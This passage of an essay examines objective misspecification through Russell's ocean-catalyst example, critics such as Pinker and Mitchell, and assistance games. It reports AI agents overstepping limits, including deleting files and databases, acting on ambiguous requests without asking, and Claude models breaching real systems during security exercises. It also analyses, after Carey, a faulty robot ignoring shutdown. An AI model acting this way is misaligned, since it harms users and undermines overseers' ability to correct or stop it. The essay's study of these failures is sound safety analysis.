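Minsky's machine, however, seizes resources because it can't solve the Riemann hypothesis with the computers it has. Claude was briefly in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing result on a related problem. This is mild evidence against Minsky's picture, since a machine that behaved as he described would have tried to get more computers.

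It is mild only because Claude was not working alone towards a fixed goal with the whole world at its disposal. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes steering the work towards the right approach before Claude pulled ahead near the end. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely on its own in the world. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, finds the proof frightening because the same abilities could speed up AI research and leave little time to prevent an uncontrollable machine. Neither view settles Minsky's case, which concerns a machine that already has the power to take what it wants.

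The mathematics also happened to be favorable. If the hypothesis had been false and its first exception lay far beyond the reach of any existing computer, a machine searching for that exception would always have had a use for another computer.

### Why the ocean example is different

Midas would give his gift back, but the people in the ocean story would still want the sea repaired and would make the same request again, this time mentioning oxygen. Theirs is the clearest case of an omission among the nine stories in the table, because the request is reasonable, the machine delivers a real benefit, and the harm comes entirely from something nobody mentioned. Russell named the general problem after Midas, which is rather awkward because Midas made a different kind of mistake.

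The people in the ocean story are also bystanders. In the climate story they are an obstacle, and in the paperclip story they are partly raw material. An inspector who knew no science could reject the climate and paperclip plans, like the cancer machine's, by looking for steps that use people or get rid of them. To reject the ocean plan, someone would have to work out what the reaction does to the air.

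A true story comes closer to the ocean example than any of the legends. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants to replace poisonous or flammable gases, and they worked very well. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it acts as a catalyst and destroys ozone, the form of oxygen that shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody designing a safer refrigerator had considered the ozone layer. The damage built up slowly enough for governments to agree in 1987 to phase the chemicals out.

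## Whether a capable machine would make this mistake

The chemists who introduced CFCs did not foresee the damage, but a machine able to invent Russell's catalyst would surely know that people breathe oxygen. Several critics think this ruins his argument. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea of a machine brilliant enough to transmute the elements yet foolish enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding an order. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues, more subtly, that nobody will "insert" goals into a generally intelligent machine, because its goals will develop in human society along with the rest of its intelligence. She argues that common sense and social judgment will then temper how it pursues them.

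In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies to a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He writes that the machine may well know that its plan causes problems for people, but those problems are "none of its concern". In the worked example, a machine that knew all of human physiology would predict the deaths accurately and still score plan B at 0.99, because this knowledge would not add a term for oxygen to the score. Russell relies here on what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

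Russell's reply answers Pinker, since the machine in the story misunderstands nothing, but it doesn't quite answer Mitchell. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Mitchell's claim is about which ones people will get when they build an intelligent machine. Russell assumes a fixed objective with something missing, an assumption Mitchell rejects. But Mitchell admits she has no proof that general intelligence has to come with humanlike traits.

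In 2019 Mitchell expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". Seven years later, Claude has helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported, and AI agents can work on one problem for more than a day without human help. People still disagree about what would count as general intelligence, but many decades now looks unlikely and centuries looks far too long. Russell also misjudged the technology. In 2022 he called the language understanding of current systems "brittle and often parrot-like", and thought the field would probably return to systems built on explicit logic and probability. Developers instead kept training neural networks on human writing, which has given his critics a better objection.

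### Objectives learned from people

Developers train present-day language models on an enormous amount of text, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers and rewards for completing tasks, rather than giving them a single written goal. If someone asks such a model how to restore the sea's pH, it will probably suggest cutting emissions or adding lime. It will also object to any plan that uses up the oxygen in the air, without being told that people need to breathe.

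Russell anticipated part of this in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, where he said that machines could learn a lot about human preferences by reading books, including novels. He also said that common kinds of reinforcement learning agent have no representation of their own objective, so they cannot consider whether it is wrong. That description does not fit today's leading models well, because they can discuss at length whether an instruction is a mistake.

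A learned objective can still have gaps. Raters judge only the cases they see, and a reward for finished work covers only what the developers thought to check. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to both learned and written objectives, although its assumptions are severe. A model may also correctly describe what someone wants and then fail to act on it. Researchers have tested this by giving models real tasks on simulated computers.

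Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 tasks for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder containing two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name, ran it without reading it, and deleted all the files. On average, the models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried out the undesired actions in 41.3 per cent. The two smallest models showed it at least as often as the average but carried out the undesired actions in only about a fifth of tasks, mostly because they lacked the skill. Their inability limited the harm they did, as Wiener said human impotence had limited the harm done by people.

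One of the transcripts looks like a small version of Russell's reply to Brooks. A model noted that a file setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure one. But the user had asked for that exact setting, so the harm was part of the request. The researchers had also refined their tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the 80.8 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

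A benchmark from November 2026 comes closer to the ocean story. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, measured how often coding agents do what the user asked and also cause a harm that the user never mentioned. In one task, a script has to add the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if someone runs it twice. An agent met the second condition by emptying the source file. The request was reasonable and the script worked, but the user lost a file. (The plan needed that loss in order to work, so in this respect the file resembles the cancer patients more than the oxygen.)

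Chen and colleagues began with 200 ordinary programming tasks. For each task, an AI model changed the wording slightly and wrote an automatic test for one particular harm. One of four weaker agents then tried the new version. The researchers kept the cases in which the agent both finished the task and caused the harm, and AI judges chose the best 150. Four stronger agents then attempted these. They completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks, but they also caused the harm in 58.2 per cent of all cases and completed only 37.0 per cent without causing it.

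The tasks were not typical, which makes those figures less alarming. A weaker agent had already failed every one of them. Some of the tasks may also be invalid, since people who checked a sample of 25 judged 84 per cent to be valid.

The rates are lower for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs by 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of the runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised. The worst results came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had been told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of these runs. Where the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change. I think 4.1 per cent is the best guide of these figures to everyday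 work, though even the clear tasks contained deliberate traps, and a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as a serious mistake.

Spelling out the limits helps a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the same tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to touch. It overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs without the statement and in none with it. In one example, three of four products asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of some important passwords. The paper also mentions real incidents in which a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent running in the programming tool Cursor erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

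In the most serious cases, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises that the instructions described as simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task, and that they tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. It did not find that the models had any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

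Like the ocean machine, these systems did damage while pursuing an assigned task, and the damage didn't require hostility. But the security exercises called for an attack, so the harm came more from attacking the wrong target than from an omission. The other cases mostly look like carelessness. Qu and colleagues made sure each task had a harmless solution, so an agent could have finished the job without doing damage, whereas the ocean machine would lose 0.39 of its score by choosing the harmless plan. The damage was limited to files, accounts and databases, and none of these studies shows a system searching through many plans and choosing a destructive one because it scored best.

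Newer models also show signs of improvement, which gives Mitchell some support. Claude Opus 5 succeeded while causing harm in 56.2 per cent of the VeriHarm tasks, compared with 72.0 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that its newer models took harmful actions much less often in a simulated repeat of the worst incident, though still at rates it considers concerning.

### Would people catch it first?

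Even if a machine proposed the catalyst, people would presumably examine it before releasing it into the sea. Pinker trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with such risks. Russell replies that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, and that it did not prevent Chernobyl or Fukushima. He also thinks an action that affects the whole world cannot be tried out first.

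This is only partly true of the ocean plan, because chemists would want to know what a new reaction uses up, and a test in a sealed tank would show them. But a trial in the open sea could be badly misleading. If engineers treated one square kilometre of water, the pH would recover, the wind would keep bringing fresh air, and the atmosphere would lose less than a billionth of its oxygen, so the trial would look like a success.

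The test works only if somebody thinks to seal the tank and measure the air, which requires noticing what the objective left out. That is still much easier than writing a complete objective in advance, because reviewers have to consider only one plan instead of every possible plan. I think a competent review would stop this catalyst, but it would be less reliable against harms that, like the damage from CFCs, appear only at full scale or after many years.

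Reviewers also need the machine to wait for their decision and the test to stay contained. Anthropic's security exercises were tests that were supposed to run offline, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet, and the tests themselves caused the harm. The company's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe.

Stopping for approval seems to help in ordinary software. In Qu and colleagues' study, the one product that asks before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model inside it. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product.

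If review failed, people might still stop the reaction or adapt to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail when people live in so many different places. Being spread out would protect people less than usual here, because air mixes around the whole planet. But most people at sea level could survive the oxygen loss Russell describes.

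### A machine that asks

Russell would rather change the objective than rely on people to catch mistakes in it. His machine's only goal would be to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. The formal version is an assistance game, which in the simplest case has one person and one robot. The robot tries to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these as it watches the person, listens to requests and asks questions.

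Plans A and B from the worked example show why such a robot would ask. Let *q* be the probability it gives to people caring about oxygen, and let asking cost 0.01. If it goes ahead with the catalyst, it expects a value of

0.99 − 2.5*q*

If it asks first, it can use the catalyst when people don't care and switch to minerals when they do. The expected value is then

0.99(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* − 0.01 = 0.98 − 0.39*q*

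Spreading minerals without asking is worth 0.60 either way.

| *q* | Use the catalyst | Ask first | Spread minerals | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.600 | Catalyst |
| 0.1% | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.600 | Catalyst |
| 1% | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.600 | Ask |
| 50% | −0.260 | 0.785 | 0.600 | Ask |
| 99% | −1.485 | 0.594 | 0.600 | Minerals |

Asking is best when *q* is between about 0.5 and 97 per cent. Above that range, the robot is sure enough of the answer to choose the minerals without asking.

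The lower limit falls as the possible harm grows, so a robot that takes the harm seriously needs very little doubt before it asks. If it thought that losing the oxygen might be a thousand times worse than assumed here, it would ask whenever *q* was above about one in 250,000.

The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to let people switch it off, because an order to stop is evidence that its plan is worse than it had estimated. The order gives a machine with a fixed objective no reason to doubt its plan. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell imagines people telling such a machine that it is destroying the world, while it carries on with the plan that is optimal for its objective.

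If *q* is exactly zero, however, the robot uses the catalyst, and no later evidence will raise *q*, because updating a probability of zero always gives zero. The omission is now in the robot's starting beliefs instead of its objective. As Russell acknowledges, the proof that such a robot does people no harm on average depends on assumptions about which preferences it considers possible at the start.

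Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly this can go. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In one of his examples, the programmers have a one in ten chance of making a sign error, so that the robot counts a large loss for people as a large gain. The error matters for half of the preferences the person might have, so it affects the outcome 5 per cent of the time. When it does, the robot takes the harmful action whatever the person advises, and the person loses 50. The average loss from the error is therefore 2.5, while the most the person can gain is 2.

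Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot expects a gain from continuing, so it ignores the order to shut down. A built-in rule that forces it to obey the switch brings the average back to 0.9, unless the robot can find a way around the switch. Carey concludes that the theory protects people only if the robot is uncertain about "all things that could possibly matter". He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small component, which engineers can check.

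Learning from behaviour also has limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is the best choice under two different goals, seeing someone take it may never make a robot certain which goal they have. The value of oxygen is hard to learn from behaviour because people who have plenty of it rarely do anything to get it, so a robot that watched only office workers would see little sign that they valued it. The robot would learn more from divers, hospitals and books, or by asking people directly.

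But a real plan would change thousands of things, and the robot would have to decide which to ask about. If each question lowered the plan's score by 0.01, 39 questions would cancel out the catalyst's advantage over minerals.

### Penalties for side effects

The other main approach keeps the objective as it is and penalizes the machine for changing the world. The penalty depends on how much the outcome of a plan differs from what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Plan B would then receive a penalty for the missing oxygen even if nobody had thought to mention oxygen.

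It is hard to decide what counts as a change and how heavily to penalise it. Repairing the sea is itself an enormous change. If the penalty is too small, the machine still uses the catalyst, and if it is too large, the machine does nothing. Researchers have tried more selective penalties. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising a machine when its actions leave it unable to reach situations it could otherwise have reached, and Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalising changes in its ability to pursue a range of other goals. They tested these ideas mostly in small simulated worlds.

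The two approaches overlap because, according to Russell, a robot in an assistance game will generally avoid changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them. This gives it a reason of its own to keep side effects small.

No leading model appears to use either approach in full. Developers who train models on human ratings do infer what people want, but they typically turn the ratings into a fixed score and optimise that. This discards the continuing uncertainty that makes Russell's robot ask. Developers rely instead on looser substitutes, such as permission prompts and written instructions to be careful. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to stop and reflect before each step, the rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.
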